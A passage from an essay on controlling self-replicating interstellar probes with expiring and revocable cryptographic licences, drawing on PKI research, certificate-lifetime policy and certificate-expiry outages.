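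Without jamming, the worst case with the filter was 1,435 seconds, about the same as with the best unfiltered methods. A forged message that passes the relay before the revocation stays ahead of it, since both travel at the speed of light, and one that passes later reaches a receiver who already has the revocation. The filter therefore helps when forged messages are waiting at the relay for a link, or when the revocation gets lost further on. It could also help in these cases between stars, but only for traffic that goes through the relays, and a thief with a powerful transmitter could bypass them.

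The simulation differs from the interstellar case in two ways that make revocation look easier. First, the simulated receiver reports missing pieces and the sender resends them until they arrive, so jamming only slows a revocation down. An origin 300 light-years away would wait 600 years for such a report, and would have to repeat every revocation for centuries without knowing whether anyone had received it. Second, the simulated thief has only a user's key, which the local authority can cancel. The thief in the running example has an issuing key, which corresponds to the local authority's own key. Under the two-level scheme, that key can be revoked only with the root key at home.

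### Help from neighbours

A revocation can't travel faster than light on its first trip, but a probe that missed it could get a copy from a neighbour. *Efficient PKI Design for Secure Communication and Collaboration in Space Networks*, a paper by Koisser, Schwarzkopf and colleagues for a 2025 European Space Agency workshop, describes satellites that pass revocations to each other whenever they are in contact. Two satellites first compare a single timestamp, plus two check bytes for each operator, which comes to 14 bytes for five operators. If one is out of date, the other helps it catch up.

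One simulation covered 6,200 satellites in Earth orbit, 33 ground stations and 28 revocations over four weeks, and assumed that 3% of the satellites would miss the first broadcast each time. Ordinary revocation lists reached 97% of the satellites after about 50 minutes, and the rest kept using old lists until they expired, up to 24 hours later. Passing revocations between neighbouring satellites reached 96% in about 12 seconds. The rest detected that they had missed a revocation and could request it, although a few with poor ground contact took a long time to get it.

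The scheme could also help protect probes against a stolen issuing key. Each authority keeps its valid certificates in a hash tree, which condenses the whole set into one short number, and signs that number. A satellite presents its certificate with a short proof that the certificate is in the tree. A certificate forged with a stolen issuing key would not be in the tree, so if the origin signed the number with a separate key, a thief would need to steal both keys.

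The simulation covers only Earth orbit, where neighbours are a fraction of a light-second apart, and Koisser and colleagues left deliberate jamming out of their threat model. Among probes, a neighbour might be five light-years away, so a copy of a missed revocation would take five years to arrive. That is still far better than asking the origin to resend it, which would take 600 years. Relaying between neighbours also makes a revocation harder to block, because its signature proves that it is genuine no matter who passes it on, and a thief would have to keep it from every probe in the region.

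### The exposure window

None of these designers had interstellar distances in mind, so what follows is a separate calculation on the running example. Suppose a thief steals an issuing key at a place A and at once radios a forged licence to probes at T. The forgery arrives after d(A,T)/c, the distance from A to T divided by the speed of light. Meanwhile somebody at A notices the theft after a delay δ and reports it to the origin O. The origin signs a revocation and sends it to T. The report takes d(A,O)/c and the revocation takes d(O,T)/c. The exposure window W is the time between the arrival of the forgery and the arrival of the revocation:

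W = δ + [d(A,O) + d(O,T) − d(A,T)] / c

The bracket is the extra distance the news travels because it has to go through the origin. A detour is never shorter than the straight line (the triangle inequality), so W is never less than δ. It equals δ when the origin lies on the straight line between the theft and the target, or when the theft happens at the origin. The extra distance is greatest when the theft happens at the target or directly behind it, as seen from the origin, and is then twice the distance from the origin to the target. In the running example, with a detection delay of ten years, W therefore lies between 10 and 610 years.

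| Place of the theft | Forged licence arrives | Revocation arrives | Exposure window | Population multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the origin | Year 300 | Year 310 | 10 years | 1.15 |
| At a station halfway | Year 150 | Year 460 | 310 years | 74 |
| Beside the probes | Year 0 | Year 610 | 610 years | 4,700 |

The years count from the theft. The last column is 2 raised to the power W/50, since the number of probes can double every 50 years. It is an upper limit, because it assumes that the thief supplies every probe and every copy with a forged licence and that raw material never runs short. It depends heavily on the doubling time. If probes took 500 years to double, as with Freitas's factory, their number would grow by a factor of only 2.3 in the worst case. If they doubled every year, like the factory in the NASA study, ten years of exposure would allow a thousandfold increase.

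When the theft happens at the origin, how long a probe is exposed does not depend on its distance. The revocation follows ten light-years behind the forged licence, so a probe 3,000 light-years away is exposed for exactly as long as one 30 light-years away. Light delay therefore does not make revocation any worse, and noticing the theft sooner shortens the window for every probe. When the theft happens beside the probes, faster detection hardly helps, since cutting δ from ten years to one would reduce the window only from 610 years to 601.

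This is a strong reason to keep the issuing keys at home, but a probe 300 light-years away that asks the origin for a licence then waits 600 years for it, unless the origin sent one in advance. A station close to the probes could respond within years, which is why Smailes and colleagues put an authority on every planet. If somebody steals the local authority's key, the exposure lasts at most 24 minutes at Mars, but six centuries at 300 light-years.

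A thief could get the longer window even from a key kept at the origin, by copying it unnoticed, carrying it to the probes without signing anything, and then issuing licences there. The first sign of the theft would appear beside the probes, so W would again be about 610 years. A in the formula is therefore best read as the place where the theft first becomes noticeable.

### When a revocation overtakes a probe

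Probes and thieves travel more slowly than light, so a revocation can catch up with them. Suppose a probe leaves the origin at speed v, and the origin sends a revocation after it Δ years later. After t years the probe has covered a distance vt and the revocation c(t − Δ). The two are equal when t = cΔ/(c − v), which gives the distance at which the revocation overtakes the probe:

x = vcΔ / (c − v)

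For a revocation that leaves 100 years after the probe, the results are:

| Speed of the probe | Overtaken at | Years after the probe's departure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 11 light-years | 111 |
| 0.5c | 100 light-years | 200 |
| 0.9c | 900 light-years | 1,000 |

A probe whose destination is closer than x arrives before the revocation and could start copying under a licence that the origin has already withdrawn. Makers of slow probes have much more time to revoke. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe takes 3,000 years to travel 300 light-years and a signal takes 300, so a revocation sent up to 2,700 years after launch still gets there first. At nine tenths of the speed of light, the revocation must be sent within 33 years.

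This works only if the probe receives the message. A probe that travels with its receiver off or its antenna pointing the wrong way would miss a single transmission. The origin could repeat its full list of revoked keys at regular intervals, and the probe's makers could require it to receive a recent list on arrival before it copies anything.

The same formula limits how far a theft can spread. Suppose that forged licences reach the probes at T and that the first copies leave immediately at a tenth of the speed of light, heading directly away from the origin. The revocation reaches T when the exposure window W closes, and overtakes the leading copies W/9 light-years beyond T. That is about 1 light-year for a theft at the origin, 34 for one at the halfway station and 68 for one beside the probes. The revocation would reach copies sooner if they went in other directions or stopped at stars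 to build more. But it can never overtake a forged licence sent by radio.

The copies built on forged licences still have working verifiers, so they too stop copying when the revocation reaches them, but this does not undo the copying that has already happened. Smailes and colleagues suggest that future work could test protocols that accept a message immediately and reverse its effects if the certificate turns out to be revoked. A spacecraft can delete a file that way, but the origin has no comparable way to take back several thousand probes.

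### What silence means

A probe that has received no revocation cannot tell whether the key is safe, the notice is still on its way, the notice passed while the probe was behind a star, or a thief is jamming the signal.

The probe must therefore choose, as the browser does, between failing open and failing closed, and Viswanathan and Templin argue that no design avoids that choice while the connection is down. They settle for eventual consistency, where every node eventually rejects a revoked key but some use old information until then. How long a delay is tolerable depends on the application, and for a probe, on how many copies it can make in the meantime.

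Regular bulletins would remove some of the doubt. If the origin promised one every year, a missing bulletin would show that something had gone wrong, though not what. But even a bulletin that arrives on time describes what the origin knew 300 years earlier. If a key were stolen near the probes, genuine bulletins listing it as valid would keep arriving on time for 610 years.

A probe gains nothing by asking the origin whether its key is still valid. The answer would arrive 600 years after the query and would already be 300 years old, like any routine bulletin arriving the same day. If the probe kept copying while it waited, the population could double twelve times, growing about 4,100-fold. If it stopped, it would lose 600 years of copying and still not know whether anyone had stolen the key in the past 300 years.

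### Revoking from closer by

The detour in the formula exists only because the origin alone can sign a revocation, a restriction that the mathematics of signatures does not require. Probes could instead accept revocations signed with the key being cancelled as well as those from the origin, as resolvers do in DNSSEC. If staff at a station beside the probes noticed that somebody had copied their issuing key, they could then warn the probes directly, and the window would shrink from 610 years to the ten years that detection took.

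A thief could also use this power, but only to make the stolen key useless, which would be a nuisance because it would stop honest copying. The origin could prevent this by signing a revocation for each issuing key in advance and leaving it with people at the station who do not hold the key. They could broadcast the revocation when needed, but it would not let them sign anything.

Local revocation fails if no honest person at the station can transmit. A thief who captures the whole station or jams it gets the full 610 years. Even a successful revocation leaves the probes without a valid issuing key. A request for a replacement would take 300 years to reach the origin, and the new certificate would take another 300 to return, so the origin would have to certify spare keys in advance and store them somewhere the thief cannot reach.

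## Can a licence that expires by itself replace revocation?

A revocation works only if a warning gets through, and a thief with a transmitter may be able to block it. A licence that expires needs no warning, because the probe may copy itself only until the end date and the origin withdraws permission by sending no further licence. But renewals must arrive, because an honest probe that hears nothing must also stop copying when its licence runs out.

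### Leases

Computer scientists came to this idea while trying to keep copies of files up to date. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a network of workstations that keep local copies of files from a central server. A local copy saves time, but it goes stale when somebody changes the original. The server can notify every workstation of the change, but if one has crashed or lost its connection, the server can't determine whether it is still using the old version.

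Their solution was the lease, a server's promise to a workstation that for a fixed time, say ten seconds, nobody will change a file without the workstation's approval. If somebody wants to change the file and the workstation doesn't answer, the server waits until the lease expires and then makes the change. Using measurements from the V operating system, Gray and Cheriton calculated that ten-second leases would cut the traffic needed to keep the copies consistent to a tenth of what it would be if workstations checked at every use.

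For files that everybody reads and hardly anybody changes, they suggested that the server regularly broadcast one extension covering all the leases. To change a file, the server leaves that file out of the next broadcast and waits for its old lease to expire. An origin could renew the licences of thousands of probes in the same way, and stop one probe by leaving its number out of the broadcast.

A lease uses up part of its term on the way to its holder. In Gray and Cheriton's model,

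usable term = granted term − delivery time − allowance for clock error

If the result is negative, the usable term is zero. They point out that a lease that expires on the way is worse than no lease, since the server still has to wait for it to end and the workstation cannot use it. They therefore suggest longer leases for distant workstations. For a probe 300 light-years away, a licence that runs from the day of signing needs a term of more than 300 years to be of any use.

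### Certificates that nobody revokes

An ordinary certificate is good until its end date unless the issuer revokes it, so anyone checking it has to find out whether that has happened. Rivest (1998), in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?*, preferred a certificate that is "good until the expiration date. Period." If the person checking wants fresher evidence, the holder gets a newer certificate from the issuer. Kerberos, a login system for computer networks, already worked like this. Williams (2010), in *A mighty fortress is our PKI, Part II*, notes that it has no revocation and makes up for that with short-lived tickets.

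Rivest also argued that the person who accepts a certificate should decide how fresh it must be, because that person suffers if it turns out to be bad. A badge-checker on the door of a sensitive room may need proof of employment that is at most a day old, which the company's weekly list can't provide. McDaniel and Rubin (2001), in *A response to "can we eliminate certificate revocation lists?"*, replied that revocation lists are still the most efficient method in some settings. They also disputed who bears the risk. In their online shopping example, which Li and Feigenbaum summarise in *Nonmonotonicity, User Interfaces, and Risk Assessment in Certificate Revocation*, the customer's liability for a stolen card number is limited and the merchant's reputation is at stake. Li and Feigenbaum mostly side with Rivest, because only the person checking the certificate can enforce a rule about freshness,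 whoever bears the loss.

A probe that accepts a forged licence loses nothing, while the origin and anyone who lives near the extra copies bear the harm. But only the probe checking a licence can refuse it, so the origin has to settle the rule for refusal before launch and build it in.

Li and Feigenbaum also explain why revocation is much harder than expiry. A certificate with dates records what the issuer believed when signing it, and that record stays true for ever. But to be sure that nobody has revoked the certificate, the verifier needs complete and current information, which no distributed system can supply. A verifier that misses a revocation notice goes on accepting a bad certificate, while one that misses a renewal refuses a good one.

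### Renewals a few bytes long

Renewals can be very small. Silvio Micali proposed a method for this in 1996 and later patented a version of it in *Scalable certificate validation and simplified PKI management* (Micali, 2014). The method relies on a hash function, which turns any input into a short number from which nobody can work out the input.

Suppose a certificate lasts a year and must be renewed daily. The issuer picks a secret number and hashes it 365 times, each time hashing the previous result. It puts the final value in the certificate and signs the certificate. On the first day the issuer publishes the value just before the final one, on the second day the value before that, and so on. Anyone can check the token for day 100 by hashing it 100 times and comparing the result with the value in the certificate. To cancel the certificate, the issuer stops publishing. Earlier tokens don't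 help a thief, because computing the next one would mean running the hash function backwards.

Rivest praised the scheme because an everyday machine can hand out the tokens while the signing key stays offline. The scheme would also suit probes, since a weak transmitter can repeat a message of a few dozen bytes for years. A chain of 200 values, released one every fifty years, would cover 10,000 years. The origin would have to put the chain's final value in the issuing key's certificate, which the root key signs, so that the issuing key would be valid only while tokens kept arriving. If the value were in each licence instead, a thief with the issuing key could start a new chain and supply its tokens.

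### Shorter certificates on the web

The web has moved towards expiry slowly, and mostly because browser makers insisted. Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules in the CA/Browser Forum, whose *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) proposed cutting the longest permitted term of a website certificate from 825 days to about a year. All seven browser makers that voted supported the proposal, but it failed because 20 of the 33 authorities voted against it. The following February, Apple acted alone. According to Entrust's *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020), Safari would refuse any certificate issued from September 2020 with a term above 398 days. Whoever designs the verifier can therefore impose a maximum term even when the issuers object.

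By April 2025 the authorities had changed their minds, and CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) passed with 25 of them in favour, none against and five abstaining. All four voting browser makers also supported it. Its sponsors argued that revocation services are often slow, incomplete or unavailable, while end dates and their enforcement by browsers are "incredibly reliable". A browser needs only the certificate and its own clock to apply an end date.

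*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the dates on which the maximum certificate lifetime falls. Certificate authorities already follow these dates, and DigiCert stays one day below each limit as a margin. Let's Encrypt is moving faster than the rules require. Its *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* (2025) set out the timetable, and its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) confirmed the next step in October 2026.

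| From | Longest term the industry allows | Let's Encrypt's default term |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| 16 February 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

Website owners who want less exposure to stolen keys can already choose certificates that last 160 hours, a little over six days. ISRG, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt, announced them in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*. It has no plan to make them the default, because many owners have not automated their renewals. The German news site heise online reported in *Let's Encrypt* that these certificates contain no address for a revocation list or a status server, so if a key is stolen, everyone has to wait for the certificate to expire.

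In 2015 a participant in the forum's mailing-list discussion *Short-Lived Certificate Ballot* objected that short-lived certificates would be the first that nobody could revoke, and preferred a short certificate combined with must-staple. The objection has some force for probes. An end date is no reason to ignore a revocation that arrives, and a verifier can easily honour both.

### Expiry does not outrun light

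Suppose the origin signs a licence for a probe at distance d. The licence takes d/c years to arrive, and the probe must be able to use it for some time after that, the usable term u. The end date must therefore be at least

d/c + u

after the day of signing. For a probe 300 light-years away and a usable term of 50 years, that makes 350 years.

Now suppose the origin changes its mind and stops signing licences. The last licence it sent lapses 350 years later. A revocation sent on the same day would arrive after 300 years, so expiry is never faster than revocation and can take up to u years longer. Li and Feigenbaum's freshness rule, which lets a verifier refuse any statement older than an age it chooses, has the same limit. A verifier 300 light-years away that set the age below 300 years would refuse everything the origin sent.

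Expiry has the advantage that nobody can block it. A thief who jams the origin's signal for a thousand years delays a revocation by that long but does not move an end date. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026), one of the best current web designs, guarantees that no browser accepts a revoked certificate after a fixed maximum delay, even if many of the parties involved are dishonest. The proof assumes that messages between honest parties arrive within a known time and that clocks stay within a known error. A jammer breaks the assumption about messages, but expiry needs only the one about clocks.

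### The thief can write any date

All this assumes that only the origin signs licences. A thief with the issuing key can sign them too, and can set the end date to the year 9999.

Rivest saw that his scheme did not cover stolen keys and proposed a separate remedy. The owner of a stolen key uses it to sign a "suicide note". Organisations called suicide bureaus collect these notes and issue certificates of health, which confirm that nobody has reported a given key as stolen. Anyone checking a signature can ask for a recent certificate. As with an expiring licence, trust then depends on regular confirmation that the key is good, rather than on a warning that it has been stolen. But a certificate from a bureau at the origin is 300 years old when it reaches the probes, and a bureau beside the probes has its own signing key, which could also be stolen.

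A maximum term doesn't stop someone who has stolen the key, even if the verifier enforces it as Safari enforces its 398-day limit on certificates. Suppose a probe refuses any licence whose start and end dates are more than 50 years apart. Each forged licence lasts at most 50 years, but the thief can sign another when it runs out. The thief doesn't even need to keep the key, because in one afternoon they could sign 200 licences, each starting when the previous one ends, to cover 10,000 years.

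Counting the 50 years from the date of signing doesn't help, because the signer also writes that date and can falsify it. In 2016 the Chinese certificate authority WoSign denied backdating certificates, then admitted to backdating 64 of them after Mozilla found forensic evidence (PKI Consortium, 2016). The false dates made the certificates appear to predate a ban on the outdated hash function they used. Mozilla planned to refuse WoSign certificates dated after 21 October 2016, and to distrust the company permanently if more backdating came to light. A probe has no investigators to check the signer's records for a false date.

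A maximum term is still worth having, because it limits what the wrong person can do with a genuine licence. It limits a thief who has the key only if the end date is somewhere the thief can't change it.

### Period keys

The expiry date belongs in the issuing key's certificate, since only the root key can sign it. The verifier should accept a licence only if that certificate is in date on the day of copying, according to the probe's own clock.

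The dates on an issuing key should refer to the day of copying, when a probe uses the licence. DTKA instead checks a key's dates against the day the sender wrote the message. That is sensible for messages that spend a long time in transit, but a thief could backdate a forged licence, so an old stolen key would stay useful for ever. In the running example, the key for years 3000 to 3050 signs licences at the origin between 2700 and 2750.

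The last step is for the origin to make a separate key pair for each 50-year period and install all the public keys in the probes before launch. A common type of public key takes 32 bytes, so the 200 keys needed for 10,000 years take up 6.4 KB. The verifier looks at the date and checks the licence with the public key for that period. It needs no certificate from home, and the origin never has to take the root key out of storage to introduce a new issuing key.

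The drawback is that the private keys for all 200 periods exist from the start, so the origin has to guard the unused ones for thousands of years. It could instead make each key when needed and certify it with the root key. A thief would then find fewer keys to steal, but the origin would have to use the root key, its most important key, every 50 years. Making the keys in batches of, say, ten is a compromise.

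If a thief steals one period key, the probes stop accepting it when its period ends. Nobody has to notice the theft, report it or send anything. With W for the exposure window under revocation, the window now becomes

the smaller of W and the time left in the period

which is at most u, at any distance. Distance drops out of the limit because the probe already had the end date before the theft happened.

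| Theft of one issuing key | Revocation alone | Revocation and 50-year period keys |
|---|---|---|
| At the origin | 10 years, population × 1.15 | 10 years, × 1.15 |
| At a station halfway | 310 years, × 74 | 50 years, × 2 |
| Beside the probes | 610 years, × 4,700 | 50 years, × 2 |
| Anywhere, if nobody notices or the thief blocks the revocation | No limit | 50 years, × 2 |

The multipliers are upper limits, as before. In the worst case the population doubles once, whereas with revocation alone it could grow by a factor of about 4,700. When the theft happens at the origin and somebody notices it within ten years, a revocation still takes effect before the licence expires, so both are worth keeping. The verifier also needs to check the date again before it switches on a finished copy. Otherwise a thief's probe could start a copy on the licence's last day and finish it years later.

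If the origin signs all licences at home, it can destroy each private key once it has sent the last licence for that period. For the years 3000 to 3050, it signs the last licence in 2750. When the probes begin to use those licences, the private key has been gone for 250 years, so a thief near the probes cannot steal it.

This also closes most of the loophole in which a thief secretly copies a key at the origin and carries it to the probes. A ship that left with the key in 2700 at nine tenths of the speed of light would arrive in 3033, with 17 years of the period left. At a tenth of the speed of light it would arrive in 5700, long after the key had expired. The thief does better by radioing the key to an accomplice near the probes, who could use it for the full 50 years. Keeping all the keys at home also means that a probe with an unforeseen need still waits 600 years for an answer.

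### When the thief takes several keys

The 50-year limit holds only if the thief gets a single key. If they break into a store beside the probes and take the current key and the keys for later periods, the exposure lasts until the last stolen key expires or the revocation arrives in year 610.

| Period keys stolen | Exposure if the revocation arrives | Population multiplied by | Exposure if the thief blocks it | Population multiplied by |
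|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 years | 2 | 50 years | 2 |
| 3 | 150 years | 8 | 150 years | 8 |
| 6 | 300 years | 64 | 300 years | 64 |
| 20 | 610 years | 4,700 | 1,000 years | 1 million |

A thief who takes 13 or more keys again has the full 610 years, and after that only revocation stops them. The origin should therefore store the private halves of future keys apart from each other and far from the current one. It could also split each private half between several holders, so that signing requires most of them to cooperate.

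A station that issues licences near the probes makes this harder, because the keys for later periods have to reach it. Suppose the origin radios each private key to the station in encrypted form shortly before its period begins. A thief who has copied the station's decryption key can read each new private key as it arrives. If somebody notices the theft after 10 years, the news reaches the origin in year 310, and keys already sent keep arriving until year 610. Period keys therefore stop a thief who gets away with one key, but not one who stays in the station or keeps listening. To stop those thieves, the station would need to hold its future keys in separate locked devices from the start and open each device only when its period began.

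### Forward-secure signatures

Forward-secure signatures seem well suited to this problem. The signer has one public key that never changes and a private key that changes every period. At the end of period 7, the signer uses a one-way calculation to derive the period 8 private key from the current one, then erases the old key. Each signature includes its period number, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key.

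A thief who steals the private key during period 8 can't work backwards to the key for period 7, so people can still trust signatures from earlier periods. That is useful for contracts and other records that people rely on long after signing. But the thief can calculate the keys for period 9 onwards, which makes this scheme worse for probes than independent keys for each period.

The periods it protects have already expired, so a probe with the correct date would reject licences for them anyway. The protection matters only if an attacker can set the probe's clock back. Independent keys give the same protection if the origin destroys each private key after its last use. Using a single public key instead saves only a few kilobytes.

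Micali's tokens run in the opposite direction. Anyone can compute all the earlier tokens from today's, but nobody can compute tomorrow's. Probes need this direction, and it depends on keeping the secret at the start of the chain safe. Key-insulated signatures, which came later, protect both past and future periods. The signing machine must get a short secret from a separate locked device at the start of each period, so a thief who breaks into the machine alone can sign only for the current period. The locked device then needs the same care as a store of future period keys.

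### How accurate the clock must be

Every date check relies on the probe's clock. If the clock is e years slow, the probe keeps accepting a stolen key for e years after its period ends, and the exposure window grows from u to u + e. If the clock is fast, the probe drops an honest licence too soon, but the origin can compensate by sending the next one a few years early. Gray and Cheriton found the same asymmetry in leases, which fail if the holder's clock is slow or the server's is fast, while the opposite errors only cause extra traffic.

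A clock error that is small compared with u therefore does little harm. If u is 50 years and the clock is one year slow, the window is 51 years and the population grows by a factor of 2.03 instead of 2. An error of one year over the 3,000-year journey is one part in 3,000, or about 29 seconds a day. With the same 2% tolerance, a six-day web certificate needs a clock that is right to within about three hours.

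Shorter periods limit the damage from a stolen key but require more keys and a more accurate clock. The last column is based on an allowed clock error of 2% of the period.

| Length of period | Keys for 10,000 years | Growth from one stolen key | Tolerable clock error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,000 | × 1.15 | 10 weeks |
| 50 years | 200 | × 2 | 1 year |
| 200 years | 50 | × 16 | 4 years |

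Gray and Cheriton note that a lease can work without a shared date. If the server sends the term as a length of time, the holder's clock only has to run at roughly the right speed. A probe's licence could then be good for "50 years from arrival". But a thief could record the licence in transit, keep it from reaching the probe and deliver it 1,000 years later, and its 50 years would start only then. A licence with calendar dates would already have expired.

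Most of the renewable offline licences proposed for AI chips meter use, so the chip does not need to know the date. Petrie's design checks that a licence's allowance of clock cycles is reasonable. This check acts as a maximum term and has the same weakness, since whoever steals the regulator's key can sign one reasonable allowance after another. Each licence number must also be higher than the last, so the thief could forge a single licence with an enormous number and make the chip refuse all the regulator's later ones. A replication licence already meters copies, but a probe that did not use its allowance would keep it for ever, and a stolen key would never lapse, so a probe also has to know the date.

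## What happens when a renewal does not arrive?

Expiry also stops an uncompromised probe from copying if its renewal is lost or someone forgets to send it. On Earth, certificates that nobody replaced before they expired have caused some very large outages.

### Outages caused by expired certificates

Google's Chromecast plugs into a television and plays video sent from a phone. On 9 March 2025 the second-generation model and the Chromecast Audio stopped working. Cyber Security News traced the failure to an intermediate certificate, the counterpart of an issuing key's certificate, which had been valid since 12 March 2015 and expired that day. After that, the check that a Chromecast was genuine failed, and owners saw an "untrusted device" message. The hardware was sound and nobody had stolen a key. Cluley (2025), in *Chromecast chaos*, pointed out that most people would next try a factory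 reset, which Google warned could make recovery harder.

Firefox had a similar failure in 2019. Its add-ons, which people install to extend the browser, all depended on one intermediate certificate. Mooney, in *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*, estimated that 40 to 50% of Firefox users had add-ons. When the certificate expired at midnight UTC on 4 May, nearly all add-ons stopped working for millions of people. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, noted that Mozilla had known the date and had already generated a replacement, but it had not expected the expiry to matter. According to Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019), engineers had earlier switched off checks on the certificates at the end of the chain, which left people confused about whether Firefox still checked the intermediate one. Nobody had tested how the browser would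 behave at a future date. The makers of a probe could run that test before launch by taking a verifier on the bench through every change of period key.

The mobile network O2 lost its data service across the UK at 4:30 in the morning on 6 December 2018, according to Ofcom's *Decision to conclude investigation O2 network outage*. Ericsson, which supplied the software connecting phones to the data network, blamed an expired certificate in two versions of the software. ITPro's *O2 outage* reported that 32 million customers lost data and that O2 would seek tens of millions of pounds from Ericsson. SoftBank's network in Japan also failed. Tech Monitor (2018) reported that the O2 outage lasted nearly 24 hours and estimated that it had affected companies in 11 countries.

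A longer outage of Microsoft 365, which began on 31 August 2026, may belong on the list. Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) printed an error message that named an expired certificate, and concluded that Microsoft had forgotten to renew it. Microsoft publicly blamed only a "core authentication configuration", and Messageware wrote that the company never confirmed the theory. Suped's *Microsoft 365 outage disrupts Exchange Online mail flow* (2026) dates full recovery to 3 September, 67 hours after the start.

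### Repairs that need a working link

All of these repairs used a channel that still worked after the failure. Google sent the Chromecasts an update, and CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch* quotes its condition: "Your device must be connected to receive the update." In Google's support thread (2025), one user argued that ten years was a reasonable lifetime for a certificate and that the real fault was the lack of an easy way to move a device to a newer certificate.

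Mozilla sent its first fix through Studies, a system it normally uses for browser experiments. Some users had to turn on data collection to receive it, and Mozilla later promised to delete the data it had gathered. Mozilla then included a permanent fix in new releases, and people with older versions could install a separate extension by hand. *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages*, from iTnews, reported that Ericsson's customers needed manual updates. Microsoft reapplied the faulty authentication components and restarted the servers that depended on them.

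A probe has no technician to visit it and no owner to install a repair. A repair could arrive by radio, but renewals also come by radio, so whatever blocked the renewal would probably block the repair. In the cases on Earth, the issuer had made a mistake and the links were working. An origin can make the same kind of mistake, and then the repair is straightforward. For example, the licence for years 3000 to 3050 has to leave by year 2700. If the origin notices in 2710 that nobody sent the licence, it can do so at once, and the probes lose the first ten years of the period. If the message left on time but got lost on the way, the origin will not find out soon enough to help.

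The origin therefore has to deal with lost renewals beforehand, by sending more of them than a probe needs.

### How many renewals should overlap?

Suppose the origin sends a renewal every r years and each one is good for u years, so that k = u/r renewals cover any given date. The period keys overlap in the same way: a new one comes into use every r years and lasts for u. If each renewal has an independent probability p of getting lost, a probe has no valid licence only when all k have failed, and the chance of that is

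p^k

If each renewal independently has a 10% chance of being lost (p = 0.1), and a probe lapses after missing three in a row (k = 3), about one probe in a thousand would have lapsed at any moment. Over 10,000 years with a renewal every 50, a single probe has about a 16% chance of lapsing at least once. A lapse would last about 55 years on average, because the next renewal will probably get through.

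A longer term and more frequent renewals both raise k, but they have different costs.

| Renewal every | Usable term | Overlapping renewals | Chance of a lapse | Silence a probe always survives | Growth from one stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 50 years | 1 | 1 in 10 | None | × 2 |
| 50 years | 150 years | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 years | × 8 |
| 10 years | 30 years | 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 years | × 1.5 |
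| 10 years | 50 years | 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 40 years | × 2 |

The fifth column is u − r, since in the worst case the silence begins just before a renewal is due, when the newest licence is r years old. The last column is based on the earlier assumptions that the population can double every 50 years and that a thief uses the key for its whole term.

Three overlapping renewals give the same protection against random losses whether the term is 150 years or 30, but the longer term lets a thief multiply the population by 8 instead of 1.5. Sending renewals more often is therefore better than lengthening their terms. This requires more keys, but they take up little memory. The origin can also repeat each message for years before its start date, which makes the chance of missing it very small. Neither measure protects against a long silence. A probe that must keep copying through a century without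 messages needs a term of more than a century, and a thief could keep copying for that long too.

### Losses with a common cause

The formula p^k assumes that each renewal is lost or delivered independently of the others. That is reasonable for bursts of radio noise, but a broken transmitter sends nothing until somebody repairs it. A war might stop transmissions for generations, and the end of the origin would stop them forever. Jamming can also cause repeated losses, since whoever can block one renewal can usually block the next.

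Even a small chance of such an event dominates the result. Suppose there is a 1% chance at any moment that something has already silenced the origin for longer than any licence lasts, and that random losses account for the rest of the 10%.

| Overlapping renewals | Chance of a lapse if losses are independent | Chance with a 1% risk of a long silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 93 |
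| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

Renewals after the third achieve almost nothing. The 1% figure is invented, but nobody has a better one because no institution has kept a transmitter running for even a few centuries.

The outages on Earth show how common causes arise. O2 and SoftBank, separate companies on different continents, failed together because they ran the same software containing the same certificate. A spare machine running that software would also have failed. Common causes can also be political. TechRadar's *Russian websites could soon be easy pickings for hackers* reported in August 2026 that sanctions had led the certificate authority GlobalSign to revoke certificates, and listed Russian banks, email and government systems among those at risk. Holding extra GlobalSign certificates would not have made a site safer.

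The remedy is to send renewals by different paths. A signed licence contains no secret, so stations at several stars could store and retransmit copies, and neighbouring probes could pass them on. The stations would keep transmitting during a war at the origin until they ran out of licences.

The origin could also send licences for many periods ahead. A probe holding genuine licences for the next six 50-year periods could keep making copies for 300 years without hearing from the origin. A stolen key would still work only in its own period, so the exposure window would stay at 50 years. But the origin could no longer stop the probes by falling silent. For those 300 years it would have to rely on revocation, which a jammer can block. It would also have to sign licences for copies that no probe had yet built, and so assign their numbers in advance.

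### What a lapsed probe should do

Some probes will eventually run out of licences, and their makers have to decide before launch what happens then. A lapse should disable as little as possible. The Chromecasts became useless, whereas PCs with expired Secure Boot certificates still start. Only copying needs a licence, so a lapsed probe should go on repairing itself, doing its scientific work and, above all, listening for licences and revocations.

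There are four plausible rules for the copying itself. The table applies them to a silence that begins when the last licence runs out.

| Rule | Population after 600 years | After 6,000 years | What a jammer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop copying for good, keep operating | × 1 | × 1 | One long jam ends copying for ever |
| Stop, and resume when a later licence arrives | × 1 | × 1 | Copying stops while the jamming lasts |
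| Grace period of 50 years | × 2 | × 2 | Fifty more years of copying on an old licence |
| Copy at a tenth of the normal rate | × 2.3 | × 4,100 | The origin cannot end copying by silence |

Having probes stop copying for good is the simplest rule to build, and it leaves a thief nothing to reactivate. But it makes the probes easy to attack. An enemy who blocked the signal for a little over 50 years would end copying in that region permanently, and the probes there would then wear out one by one.

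If the probes wait for a later licence instead, a jammer can stop them from copying only for as long as it keeps transmitting. A waiting probe must keep its receiver and clock working and its public keys for later periods intact, perhaps for centuries. Its self-repair routines should not restore it to its state at launch, as a factory reset would.

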